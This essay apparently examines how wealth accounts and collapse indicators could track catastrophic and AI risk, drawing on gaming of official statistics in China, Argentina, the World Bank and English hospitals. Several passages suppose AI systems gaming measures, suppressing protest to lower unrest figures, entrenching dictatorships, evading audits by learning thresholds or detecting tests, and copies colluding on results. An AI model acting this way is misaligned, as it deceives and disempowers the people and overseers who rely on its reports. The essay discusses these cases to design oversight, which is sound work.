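In *Welfare Measurement under Threats of Environmental Catastrophes*, Tsur and Zemel (2005) worked out how the threat of catastrophe affects the accounts. In their model, a natural resource helps prevent a catastrophe, and the yearly risk, *h*, rises as people use up the resource. The damage, *ψ*, is the drop in the present value of future consumption when the catastrophe occurs. In their "doomsday" case, nothing is left afterwards, so the damage equals that entire value. Because the future may never arrive, people discount it at *r* + *h* instead of the ordinary rate *r*.

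If everyone took into account how their own actions affect the risk, green net national product, which is output corrected for changes in natural capital, would measure welfare correctly. But each company tends to treat the risk as beyond its control, and then net product overstates welfare whenever the risk is rising. The error is the present value of each future increase in *h* multiplied by the damage at that time:

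overstatement = ∫ (d*h*/d*t*) × *ψ* × (discount factor at *r* + *h*) d*t*

Suppose an economy produces and consumes 100 a year and faces a doomsday risk that starts at 0.1% a year and rises by 0.01 percentage points annually. If nobody accounts for the increase in risk, net product is measured as 100, but the correct figure is about 95 at a discount rate of 4% and about 69 at 1%.

Tsur and Zemel propose taxing the use of the protective resource by an amount equal to the harm from the extra risk. A regulator could estimate this harm for a reservoir or a nuclear plant, but for human extinction there is no record of past events from which to estimate *h*. The model also has the awkward implication that a planner who treats the risk as fixed would invest less in the future of a more dangerous world, because a higher *h* raises the effective discount rate.

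Even if each risk is priced correctly, many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose the world consumes $80 trillion a year and an AI system is considering a project with a $3 billion gain and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. At a discount rate of 4%, future consumption is worth 25 times the yearly amount, so the risk costs $2 billion and the system would accept the project. At 1%, the risk costs $8 billion and the system would refuse. Ten thousand such projects would together carry about a 1% chance of extinction, and at the 4% rate the system could approve every one. A fixed limit on the total risk would prevent this, though the system's operators would still have to trust someone's estimate of each project's risk.

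### Rising output and falling wages

Automation can lower measured human capital, which depends on wages, and still raise total wealth. Suppose a country's output is 100, of which workers earn 60 and the owners of other capital earn 40. AI systems then double output to 200, but workers' earnings fall to 40 while the owners' rise to 160. If statisticians value both kinds of capital by what they earn, at the same discount rate, human capital falls by a third, other capital quadruples and total wealth doubles.

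Total wealth would be the same whether a few companies or the workers owned the machines, so a rise in the total is falsely reassuring if a few companies own them.

Human capital estimates may also give a late warning. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple model in which wages rise during the first stage of automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything. An estimate of human capital based on current wages would rise until the collapse began. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies and individuals to invest less in skills once they foresee automation. Genuine savings counts education spending, so it might fall earlier, but the drop could also mean that people were sensibly skipping training they no longer needed.

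### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system seizes power. They argue that governments and economies serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because governments and companies need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This need is easy to overlook because it has always existed. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

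If AI systems do people's work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that don't. Household income and spending will then be a smaller share of the economy. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits will have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. AI systems may also produce most of the news and entertainment, and become people's advisers and companions. Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist, because the companies that gain from automation can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion.

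Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps through share ownership or a basic income, but control a shrinking part of the economy, which may still appear to be "thriving by traditional metrics". Inclusive wealth could rise throughout. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Accounts based on market prices might still show growing wealth, because land is worth more under a data centre than under a farm, whereas a true shadow price would reflect only what the land does for people.

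Oil-rich states offer a partial test of the claim about governments. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman neglect their citizens because they earn most of their income from oil, and proposes taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so. It says most people in these states live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, both high-income countries. Citizens of those two countries have little say in government, so their situation is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and has remained democratic, so a state's source of income doesn't determine how it treats its people, at least where strong institutions predate the oil income.

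Jedlička (2026) makes the most detailed criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organize against it and sometimes reverse it, and expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that economic, political and cultural pressures would undermine the attempt. Neither side can show how strong the resistance would be. Jedlička's objection makes disempowerment less certain and good indicators more important, because people are more likely to organize against a loss they can see.

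*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form of company for AI agents. Critics might have a related worry, that such companies would accumulate much of the economy. The paper argues that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that protection against most kinds of disempowerment has to be political. This is a reasonable defence of the proposal, but it assumes that people will keep enough political power to secure that protection, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

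*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of power as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. Even heavy dependence on AI isn't enough by this standard, since people might still be able to change course. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, makes a similar distinction for individuals. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice hasn't necessarily lost power, but may have if the advice distorts their view of reality or leads them to act against their own values.

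None of these replies would make disempowerment visible in a wealth account, even if it proved temporary. Labour's share of national income and household spending's share of GDP would help, and many countries already publish both. In the example where a country's output doubles, labour's share falls from 60% to 20% while total wealth doubles. An operator could set an alarm on labour's share, though it would not detect a loss of political influence among people who still earn good wages.

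## Studies of past collapse: whether fragility can be measured in advance

To price resilience, economists need to know how close a society is to a threshold and what crossing it would cost. Some researchers don't try to price it and instead look for signs of fragility in the historical record. They have used timber from buildings, the start and end dates of states, wages and public debt, and a computer model of the world economy.

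### Slow recovery from shocks

A society far from collapse recovers quickly from a bad harvest, but recovery takes longer if whatever holds the society together is weakening. Scientists call this critical slowing down and have found it before abrupt changes in ecosystems, the climate and the human body.

A simple equation shows what to look for:

this year's deviation from normal = *φ* × last year's deviation + a new shock

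If *φ* is 0.5, less than 1% of a shock remains after seven years. If *φ* is 0.9, about 48% remains, so shocks accumulate and the variance of the fluctuations is about four times as large. As a society loses resilience, its autocorrelation (how closely each year resembles the one before) and variance should therefore both rise. Researchers can calculate both without knowing where the threshold is.

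*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) looked for these signs among maize farmers in what is now the southwestern United States. Tree rings in timber from ruined buildings show when people felled each tree, and the number of trees felled each year from about 500 to 1300 serves as a record of construction. Construction boomed and collapsed several times, and after most collapses people changed where they lived and how they built and made pottery.

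The team removed the long-run trend from each boom and calculated autocorrelation, usually over a moving 60-year window. Autocorrelation rose before four of the five collapses. Using randomized series, the team estimated a 0.38% probability that such a pattern would arise by chance. Drought alone does not explain the collapses well, because the farmers had survived equally bad droughts earlier without a collapse.

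The exception was the most drastic event, the departure of the entire remaining farming population from the Four Corners region in the late 1200s. The preceding decades show no consistent warning, but that period was so short that the team had to use a 20-year window, so the test may have been too weak to detect one. Scheffer and colleagues think the cause was external, a combination of a harsher climate and pressure from other groups, so a society can apparently fail without first becoming slow to recover.

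A more general problem is that the team dated the collapses from the data and then tested only the years leading up to them. The 0.38% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the same signs appear when no collapse follows. Selecting cases that ended in collapse can also create the pattern. Even a robust society may fail after an unlucky run of bad years, and that run will look like slow recovery in the record because one bad year followed another. The randomized series don't correct for this, because the team didn't select them for ending in collapse.

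Other researchers have reported similar signs before population collapses in Neolithic Europe, so the evidence isn't confined to one region. But such tests on societies are rare, according to *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, an earlier study of the same part of America.

### Whether states weaken with age

If states lose resilience over time, old states should be more likely to fall than young ones. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) tested this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. They used two databases of premodern states, MOROS with 324 states and Seshat with 291.

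The databases contain fewer early endings than they would if states faced the same risk at every age. With a constant 0.5% annual risk, for example, 22% would end within 50 years. The team concluded that the risk rises steeply for about two centuries and then levels off. Ageing is much harsher on humans, whose risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

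The missing early endings may have another explanation. *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (Wand, 2024) points out that a state that fell quickly may have left few traces, or historians may have classified it as an uprising. England's republic, for example, lasted eleven years. Researchers also sampled most of the Seshat data at 100-year intervals, so a state that lasted 30 years has only a 30% chance of having existed on a sampling date.

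Wand assumed that a state's risk of ending never changes with age, but that longer-lived states are more likely to enter the database. This model fits the MOROS data about as well as the ageing model does, and the Seshat data slightly less well. The databases therefore can't show whether young states were sturdier or whether many that died young are missing. Modern records give some support to the second possibility, though they cover changes of political system rather than the ends of states. *Cliophysics*, a study of political systems in Africa, found that in some countries the risk of such a change was high at first, then fell, and later rose again.

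The databases also count very different events as endings. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) includes full collapses, coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, and Rome's change from republic to empire. Kemp's BBC article, *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, reports that the ageing pattern remained when the team left out dynasties. But MOROS excludes the Maya, the Indus Valley civilization and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. An earlier study of 42 empires found no effect of age.

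The end of a state isn't always bad for its people either. Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) draws on more than 440 lifespans and, according to Publishers Weekly, argues that out-of-control oligarchy causes societies to break down. Kirkus Reviews reports that Kemp puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, and of the largest states at 155, and argues that Somalia was better off without its dictatorship. An AI system rewarded for making states last could do so by making a dictatorship permanent. A state's age would also be useless as a warning sign, because it increases every year whatever the system does.

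Territory might seem to be a better measure of a state's strength. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fitted the same curve to the territory of fourteen empires. In their model, an empire of size *x* changes at this rate:

rate of change = *r* × *x* × (1 − e^(*αt*))

Here *t* is time, and *r* and *α* are positive numbers fitted to each empire. The exponential term stands for the growing cost of administration. For Britain, the fitted *α* is about 7% a year, close to the growth of the Colonial Service, which went from roughly 1,000 officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

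The good fit is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the declines. The equation makes every empire shrink once *t* passes zero, and all fourteen had already shrunk when the team chose them. The team also removed some abrupt changes as probable reporting errors, including the Mongol Empire's fall from 24 to 11 million square kilometres in a single year. Sudden losses are the most important ones for an alarm to catch. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, a model of state collapse, suggests that size could even be a misleading sign of stability, because states often collapse at the height of their power.

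### Turchin's political stress index

The historian Peter Turchin tries to measure the pressures that make unrest likely, leaving aside the events that set it off. The sociologist Jack Goldstone developed the original index to study revolutions. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, give the version used for the United States, which multiplies three factors:

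- Popular distress is the inverse of wages relative to GDP per person, multiplied by the share of people living in cities and the share aged 20 to 29.
- Elite competition rises when there are more members of the elite for each government post, and when their incomes fall relative to GDP per person.
- State weakness is public debt as a share of GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

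Suppose relative wages fall by 20%, debt rises from 60% to 90% of GDP, and distrust rises from 60% to 80%. Popular distress then rises by 25% and state weakness doubles, so the index rises to 2.5 times its earlier level even if elite competition stays the same.

The calculation needs no shadow prices or discount rate, and most of its inputs are ordinary statistics. The exception is the elite factor, because the model estimates the number of elite members from wages instead of counting them. It assumes that low wages leave more money for others to rise into the elite. Wages therefore affect two of the three factors, so the index rests on less independent evidence than it appears to.

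In 2010 Turchin forecast in the journal *Nature* that the next decade was likely to bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe, even though unrest there had been declining for decades. He also expected a separate 50-year cycle of violence to peak in the United States around 2020.

Turchin and Korotayev later checked the forecast against a database of demonstrations and riots up to 2018. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and Britain showed a similar pattern. Peaceful demonstrations were about five times as common as riots in the United States, whereas riots had dominated in the 1960s. In a postscript, they described the killing of George Floyd in 2020 as the kind of event that triggers unrest when pressure is already high.

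The forecast was right about the direction of change, but this is only one success. It included no probability and no number of riots that would have proved it wrong, and unrest was so low in 2010 that it had much more room to rise than to fall. Unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain, for which Turchin and Korotayev had no fully developed model. A cause common to all five countries, such as the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of social media, could have increased unrest regardless of each country's index value.

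Turchin and Korotayev also cite about twenty detailed studies of past crises. They concede that the earliest were partly circular, because Goldstone had used some of the same data to build the theory, but regard most of the later ones as valid tests. A stricter 2026 review, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, classifies only two of 35 works centred on the theory as attempts to test it, and one of those is Turchin and Korotayev's own. A list of crises also can't show how often the index rose without a crisis.

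The index might help as an alarm, but low unrest would be a bad target. The database counts any peaceful protest against the government by at least 100 people. An AI system could reduce unrest by making protest impossible, which would remove one of the ways people resist losing power. It could improve the index itself by persuading people to trust a government that didn't deserve it.

### Fifty years of *The Limits to Growth*

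*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book commissioned by the Club of Rome, used a computer model called World3 to simulate population, industry, food, resources and pollution up to 2100. Its best-known scenario ends in collapse during this century. Economists such as Robert Solow objected that scarcity would raise prices and so encourage people to find substitutes. Donella Meadows and her colleagues, who wrote the book, replied that growth still ended in decline even in scenarios with very fast technical progress, unless people also changed their priorities.

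*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model with data on ten variables. The table shows how often each scenario matched the data most closely, with ties counted for every scenario involved.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | historical trends continue | collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
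| Business as usual 2 | twice the natural resources | collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilized world | the same, with new social priorities | stable population and high welfare | 3 |

We can learn little from these counts about which future is coming. The scenarios hardly differ before 2020, so data from earlier years fit most of them fairly well. Of the two scenarios that fit best, one ends in collapse and the other in a moderate decline. Pollution, which causes that collapse, was also the variable that fitted worst. The model's figure was about 20% too low by one measure of pollution and about 65% too high by another.

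Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a program to adjust up to 35 of the model's parameters to fit the data better. This reduced the overall error by 18% and produced a collapse between 2024 and 2030, caused by resource depletion. The data also fitted the original business-as-usual scenario slightly better than the version with twice the resources, the reverse of Herrington's ranking.

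The model fit the data better overall, but its error for human welfare doubled, and the program set the share of working-age people in the labour force at 102%, which is impossible. Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable, so an operator would have had little reason to treat 2024 as a deadline. They also warn that the model's equations may no longer hold once a collapse begins. They note that welfare, education and death rates worsened around 2020, which is consistent with the model, but the pandemic could explain this without any limit to growth.

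### False alarms and a global society

Even an accurate indicator gives mostly false alarms when collapse is rare. Suppose one state in 200 collapses each year, and an indicator detects every coming collapse but gives a false alarm for 5% of the states that survive the year. About one alarm in eleven would be correct.

The historical studies include too few quiet periods to estimate a false-alarm rate reliably. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5% per period, researchers would need about 59 independent quiet periods with no false alarms. With the Pueblo study's 60-year window, that would take about 3,500 years of annual records. Researchers could combine data from many societies, but few left records as precise as the Pueblo timber.

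It is also unclear whether premodern patterns apply today. Scheffer said in a University of Exeter press release that modern societies can't expect to be immune to the mechanisms that destabilized earlier ones, but also told the Dutch university magazine Resource, in *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), that modern technology and international cooperation may have a stabilizing effect. Andrew Curry argues in *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) that close connections can also spread a crisis. People could often move elsewhere when past states fell, as the Pueblo farmers did, but nobody could move away from a global collapse. The databases also contain no example of one.

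A 60-year window would also be too slow to catch damage that AI systems did within months, but the same method could work on faster data, since 60 daily observations take two months. Operators could track how long electricity supplies, hospitals or payment systems take to recover after ordinary failures, and treat slower recovery as a reason for review.

An AI system that managed those services could unintentionally hide the signal. If it prevented every small failure, operators would have no recoveries to measure, and people would forget how to cope without it. Operators could test for this dependence by switching the system off in one district for a day, with safeguards for patients and other vulnerable people, and measuring how long people take to restore normal service. Repeating the drill every year would show whether people were becoming more dependent on the system, but not whether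 the whole society was close to collapse.

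## Government records: what happens to a statistic once people are judged by it

Hardly anyone has won a promotion or lost a job because of a country's genuine savings, so there is almost no evidence of how people would treat the figure if their careers depended on it. Growth rates, inflation, business rankings and hospital waiting times have mattered much more to the officials responsible for them. Some officials falsified the figures, others shifted effort towards what was measured and neglected the rest of their work, and some improved the service.

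### Growth rates and night-time lights

A government can exaggerate its economic growth more easily than the brightness of its towns at night. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) therefore uses satellite images of night-time light to test whether autocracies inflate their figures. It compares how much GDP growth 184 countries reported for the same increase in light between 1992 and 2013. Suppose democracies report 3% more GDP when their light increases by 10%, and autocracies report 4%. Either the two kinds of economy use light differently or the autocracies' figures are too high.

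Economies use light differently, so Martinez adjusted for economic structure, level of development and many other characteristics, but the gap remained. A draft from April 2018, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, also found that the gap was larger in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. This timing is stronger evidence of manipulation than the gap itself, because a country's economic structure doesn't change with the electoral calendar.

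Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. A summary of the paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a country that grows by 2% a year and reports 2.7%. Over 20 years, its economy would grow by 49% but appear to have grown by 70%. The estimate is an average, so it can't show that any particular autocracy is lying.

The estimate that autocracies overstate their growth by 35% assumes that democracies report theirs accurately, which they may not. Chan and co-authors used night-time lights to study democracies and found that overstated growth tended to precede gains in support for the government. If democracies exaggerate too, autocracies overstate their growth by more than 35%.

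Martinez said in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* that autocracies inflate their figures for public investment and government consumption but leave their trade figures alone, because outsiders can check them.

China's local figures also go wrong on investment. Local officials are rewarded for meeting growth and investment targets, and local governments fund the statistical bureaus and decide whom to promote in them. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) added up the provinces' GDP figures and found that since the mid-2000s the total had exceeded national GDP by about 5%. By 2016, the provinces' total investment exceeded the national figure by about 13% of GDP. Their total consumption matched the national figure almost exactly.

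The National Bureau of Statistics adjusts the local figures for this bias before it publishes national GDP. Chen and colleagues tested whether it adjusts them enough by comparing industrial output with revenue from value-added tax. Tax revenue is harder to falsify than output because a computer network matches each firm's tax records with those of its suppliers and customers. Until 2016, local governments also had to pass 75% of the revenue to the central government, so inventing tax revenue, unlike inventing output, would have cost them money.

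The Bureau's corrections seemed about right until 2007 or 2008. After that, reported industrial output grew faster than the tax revenue from it, which fell from 12.9% of industrial GDP in 2007 to 9.3% in 2016. Chen and colleagues considered several changes in tax policy and concluded that they could not explain the gap after 2009. They estimate that official figures overstated China's yearly growth by about 1.8 percentage points between 2010 and 2016. A second estimate, which used night-time lights, electricity use, rail freight and other indicators, also found the corrections too small after 2008.

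Official figures also overstated China's 2016 saving rate by about 7 percentage points. Genuine savings calculated from those figures would be overstated by the same amount, which is large compared with the average of 7.8% of GDP in McLaughlin and colleagues' historical database.

### Argentina's two inflation rates

In 2006, with inflation in double digits, Argentina's government began pressing its statistics institute to change its methods. *Learning from Potentially-Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) reports that the government asked staff to reveal which shops they collected prices from, and to use official controlled prices even for goods the shops didn't have. In February 2007 the government took over the institute and fired the statistician in charge of the consumer price index. Reported monthly inflation immediately fell from 1.1% to 0.4%.

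*Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) measured inflation independently, using software that recorded prices from supermarket websites every day in five Latin American countries. Between October 2007 and March 2011, online and official inflation were similar in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In Chile, they averaged 3.00% and 3.19% a year. In Argentina, online prices rose by 20.14% a year and official prices by 8.38%. The use of supermarket prices is unlikely to explain this gap, because the same method gave results close to official inflation in the other four countries.

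The false inflation rate also distorted other statistics. Using online prices to measure inflation, Cavallo estimated that 25.9% of Argentines were in poverty, rather than the official 9.9%, and that economic growth in early 2011 was 0.5%, rather than 10%. A false inflation rate would distort wealth accounts too, because statisticians must adjust for inflation to compare wealth across years.

The false figures don't seem to have fooled many people. In a survey experiment in December 2012, Cavallo and colleagues told respondents that inflation was 10%, 20% or 30%, and attributed the figure to either an official or an unofficial source. Respondents corrected for the bias in the official figures rather than ignoring them, and treated an official 10% much like an unofficial 20%. They could do this because the gap between official and unofficial figures had been fairly steady for years. An unpredictable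 bias would have been much harder to correct.

Public exposure didn't stop Argentina's government from manipulating its inflation figures. From March 2008, anyone could look up an inflation rate, calculated from online prices, that was three times the official one. The government fined private forecasters in 2011 and later threatened them with prosecution. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013. A new official index in 2014 agreed with the unofficial ones at first and then diverged from them. The manipulation ended only in December 2015, after voters elected a new government. An independent measure of what an AI system is doing would be equally ineffective if nobody with the power to stop the system had to respond to the measure.

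### Changes that someone could defend

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), written by lawyers the Bank had hired, describes how China's rank changed shortly before publication in 2017. China had ranked 78th the year before and was 85th in the final draft. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about the ranking, and the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital.

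Aides to the Bank's president asked what would happen if staff included Hong Kong's data in China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. Senior managers rejected that on political grounds. They also considered counting only whichever of Beijing and Shanghai scored better, but the same rule would have helped rival countries. Staff then looked for entries open to some "reasonable question" and changed three. One was China's credit for a law on secured loans, which experts disagreed about. The changes raised China's score by nearly a point and put it back in 78th place.

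Machen and colleagues concluded that the pressure came from aides to the Bank's president and from Kristalina Georgieva, then its chief executive. Georgieva rejected the findings about her role in a statement reported in Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. The investigators say they don't mean to imply that any Chinese official acted improperly.

In the 2020 edition of the World Bank's report, Jordan was due to appear as the most improved country. A director had staff recheck Jordan's figures, which were correct. Staff then raised Saudi Arabia's score enough to overtake Jordan. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects that the ranking covered. Staff reported the irregularities in June 2020. The Bank published an internal audit that December and ended the report in 2021.

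The bias came from reopening only the entries that could help China, so an auditor who looked at the country's three new entries one at a time might have approved them all. The Bank could have prevented this by requiring staff to reopen any disputed entry for every country at once, but it had few written rules about late changes. Staff who objected therefore couldn't point to a rule their managers had broken, and many feared for their jobs.

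Investors and voters give the Bank's wealth accounts little attention, so countries have had much less reason to press the Bank about them. But the accounts contain many more entries on which experts disagree.

### English hospitals and ambulances

From 2001, the English National Health Service (NHS) rated each of its local organizations, known as trusts, from zero to three stars every year. The rating depended heavily on a few key targets, and managers of poorly rated trusts risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared England with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings.

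In March 2003, according to official figures, almost no patients in England had been waiting more than a year for hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Results for one ambulance target also suggest that the ratings made a difference. Since 1996, ambulances had been supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40%. Once the target counted towards the stars, even the worst trust reported nearly 70%.

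Some of this improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" slower response times to bring them under eight minutes. In some records, the number of calls jumped at exactly eight minutes and dropped just afterwards. Trusts also differed in what they counted as a life-threatening emergency. Some put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%.

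Shifting effort toward a target could do as much harm as lying about the figures. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The hospital could have done this while reporting accurate waiting times for new patients, in which case an audit of those figures would have found nothing wrong.

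Patient surveys give some idea of how much of the improvement was real. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. In a survey two years earlier, 69% had said so. If the two surveys are comparable, waits did get shorter, though by less than the official figures suggest. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, also found that patients became more satisfied as waits fell.

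Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody audited the data systematically. The studies they cite found gaming in 7% to 33% of the trusts examined. Bevan and Hood don't recommend abolishing targets, since the alternatives also have serious problems.

### What made gaming harder

Investigators caught most of the false figures by comparing them with a second source, such as satellite images, tax records, shop prices or patient surveys. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* suggests that governments might report more honestly if observers routinely corrected GDP figures using night-time light. This could work for a while, but lights are a reliable check partly because nobody gains by changing them. A government that expected the correction could game it by leaving its street lights on.

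Independent statisticians also helped when they had their own data. China's National Bureau of Statistics kept its corrections fairly accurate for several years, even though it relied on local data and, according to NBER's *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate*, had no power over local governments. In Argentina, provinces that weren't aligned with the federal government kept publishing their own price indexes. Cavallo and colleagues used an unofficial inflation index based on figures from nine provinces.

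Audits found problems, but they were rare. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 English trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. The government had little reason to want more checks because it also benefited from good results. Bevan and Hood compare this with the Soviet Union, where the ministries that supervised factories depended on the same output figures and often helped to inflate them. Auditors therefore need to answer to someone who doesn't benefit when the figures look good.

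Bevan and Hood also recommend in-person inspections and some secrecy about when and how inspectors will measure performance. Their example is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistical test of death rates, run on old records, would have identified Shipman by 1988. But if he had known the threshold for an investigation, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. An alarm for an AI system has the same weakness if the threshold is available to the system. Operators could vary the threshold at random within a range, or add inspections that the system can't predict.

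### Rewarding officials for wealth

*Moving Beyond GDP in China* (2024) proposes giving wealth accounts the kind of importance that GDP has for Chinese officials. A group of experts wrote it for the China Council for International Cooperation on Environment and Development, which advises the Chinese government, but it represents their personal views and isn't council policy. The paper recommends that China publish wealth figures alongside GDP, make them central to its five-year plans, and align officials' incentives with "wealth—rather than income—maximization".

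There is a good case for the proposal. The experts cite a study of 30 Chinese provinces between 2000 and 2016, in which Inner Mongolia had the fastest GDP growth, at 15% a year, while its wealth grew by only 1.6%. An official rewarded for GDP has little reason to care about the difference. The English ambulance figures suggest that a reward for wealth growth could change this quickly, and some of the change would probably be real. But the proposal doesn't discuss gaming, and officials would have many ways to game a wealth account.

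| Entry | Where officials would have discretion | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Produced capital | the cost of investment projects, and how fast assets wear out | tax records and satellite images of building sites |
| Human capital | future earnings, and the quality of schooling | wage records and independently marked tests |
| Minerals | how much is worth extracting, and future prices | outside geologists, for the quantity only |
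| Forests, wetlands and soil | their condition, and the price of services that nobody sells | satellite images and random field visits, but not for the price |
| Carbon damage | the harm from each ton | fuel records, for the number of tons only |

Produced capital is the most obvious risk, because local governments already overstate investment. In a wealth account, the false figures would also accumulate. If a province invented 5 billion yuan of investment every year and its statisticians assumed 5% annual depreciation, after ten years the accounts would include about 40 billion yuan of capital that didn't exist. Even with honest reporting, accounts that value buildings at cost would count an empty apartment block as wealth.

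Prices are harder to check than quantities. A satellite can show how much forest a province has left, but nobody can measure what that forest will be worth to people over the next century. Estimates made in good faith already differ on whether many countries are getting richer, so a biased price would be hard to tell from an ordinary difference in method. An error in the price would probably be discovered only after the official who chose it had retired.

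China could reduce this risk by having provinces report only quantities, while a national office set all prices and revised them for every province at the same time. It could also leave some assets out of the total that officials are rewarded for. The experts suggest non-monetary indicators for social capital and for natural services that have no substitute. These indicators could serve as limits that must not be breached, however much wealth increases.

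The experts also recommend trial accounts for one region, such as the city of Ordos, or for a state-owned company. A trial would show whether statisticians can produce the figures, but not how officials would treat them once promotions depended on them, unless some promotions did during the trial.

### How an AI system differs from a ministry

Most of the protections in these cases depended on people who disagreed or had different interests. Local governments in China had reason to overstate output but not tax revenue. Argentine provinces run by the opposition published price figures that embarrassed the federal government. Staff at the World Bank eventually reported what had happened there. Of nine English NHS trusts that had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, four identified the problem themselves.

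Copies of one AI model could compile the investment figures, match the tax records and interpret the satellite images. If those copies all favoured the same result, agreement between the three sources would be little evidence that the result was accurate. Operators would need at least one source that the system couldn't influence, such as a household survey carried out by people, and an office with the authority to act on the results.

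Officials also often falsified figures clumsily. Ambulance staff left a jump in recorded response times at eight minutes, and Argentina's official inflation rate stayed at around a third of the rate calculated from online prices for years. A capable AI system that knew how investigators look for false data could avoid such patterns in every entry in the accounts at once. The size of the effects in these cases, such as 35% for autocratic growth rates, is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI system could distort a wealth account.

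An AI system may be easier to investigate than a ministry in one respect. Its operators can give two copies the same data, tell only one that it will be rewarded for a high figure, and compare their accounts. No government could run that test on its officials. The test would work only if neither copy realized it was being tested.

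## Theorems and experiments: what strong optimization does to an imperfect measure

Officials who gamed their figures had limited time, and colleagues or auditors sometimes caught them. Researchers have used mathematics and experiments to study what happens when an optimizer searches much harder than those officials did. The outcome depends mainly on what the measure leaves out and on how large its rare errors are.

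### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimization can break the link between a measure and a goal:

- Regressional failure: the option with the highest score usually owes part of that score to error, so it is worse than it looks.
- Extremal failure: very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the measure no longer tracks the goal.
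- Causal failure: the person using the measure intervenes in a way that changes how it relates to the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' marks without teaching them more.
- Adversarial failure: someone with other aims exploits the measure.

Regressional failure happens with every inexact measure, but it needn't do much harm. Suppose the true merits of a country's investment plans have a variance of 4, the errors in their scores have a variance of 1, and the two are independent and follow bell curves. A formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, then implies that a plan scoring 10 points above average has an expected true merit 10 × 4/(4 + 1) = 8 points above average. A planner can allow for this difference, and the plan with the highest score still has the highest expected merit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional failure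 as seemingly the easiest kind to beat. With the other three kinds, a higher score can mean a worse plan.

### What happens to omitted assets

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a robot in a world with limited resources. The robot's owner cares about several attributes of that world but scores the robot on only some of them.

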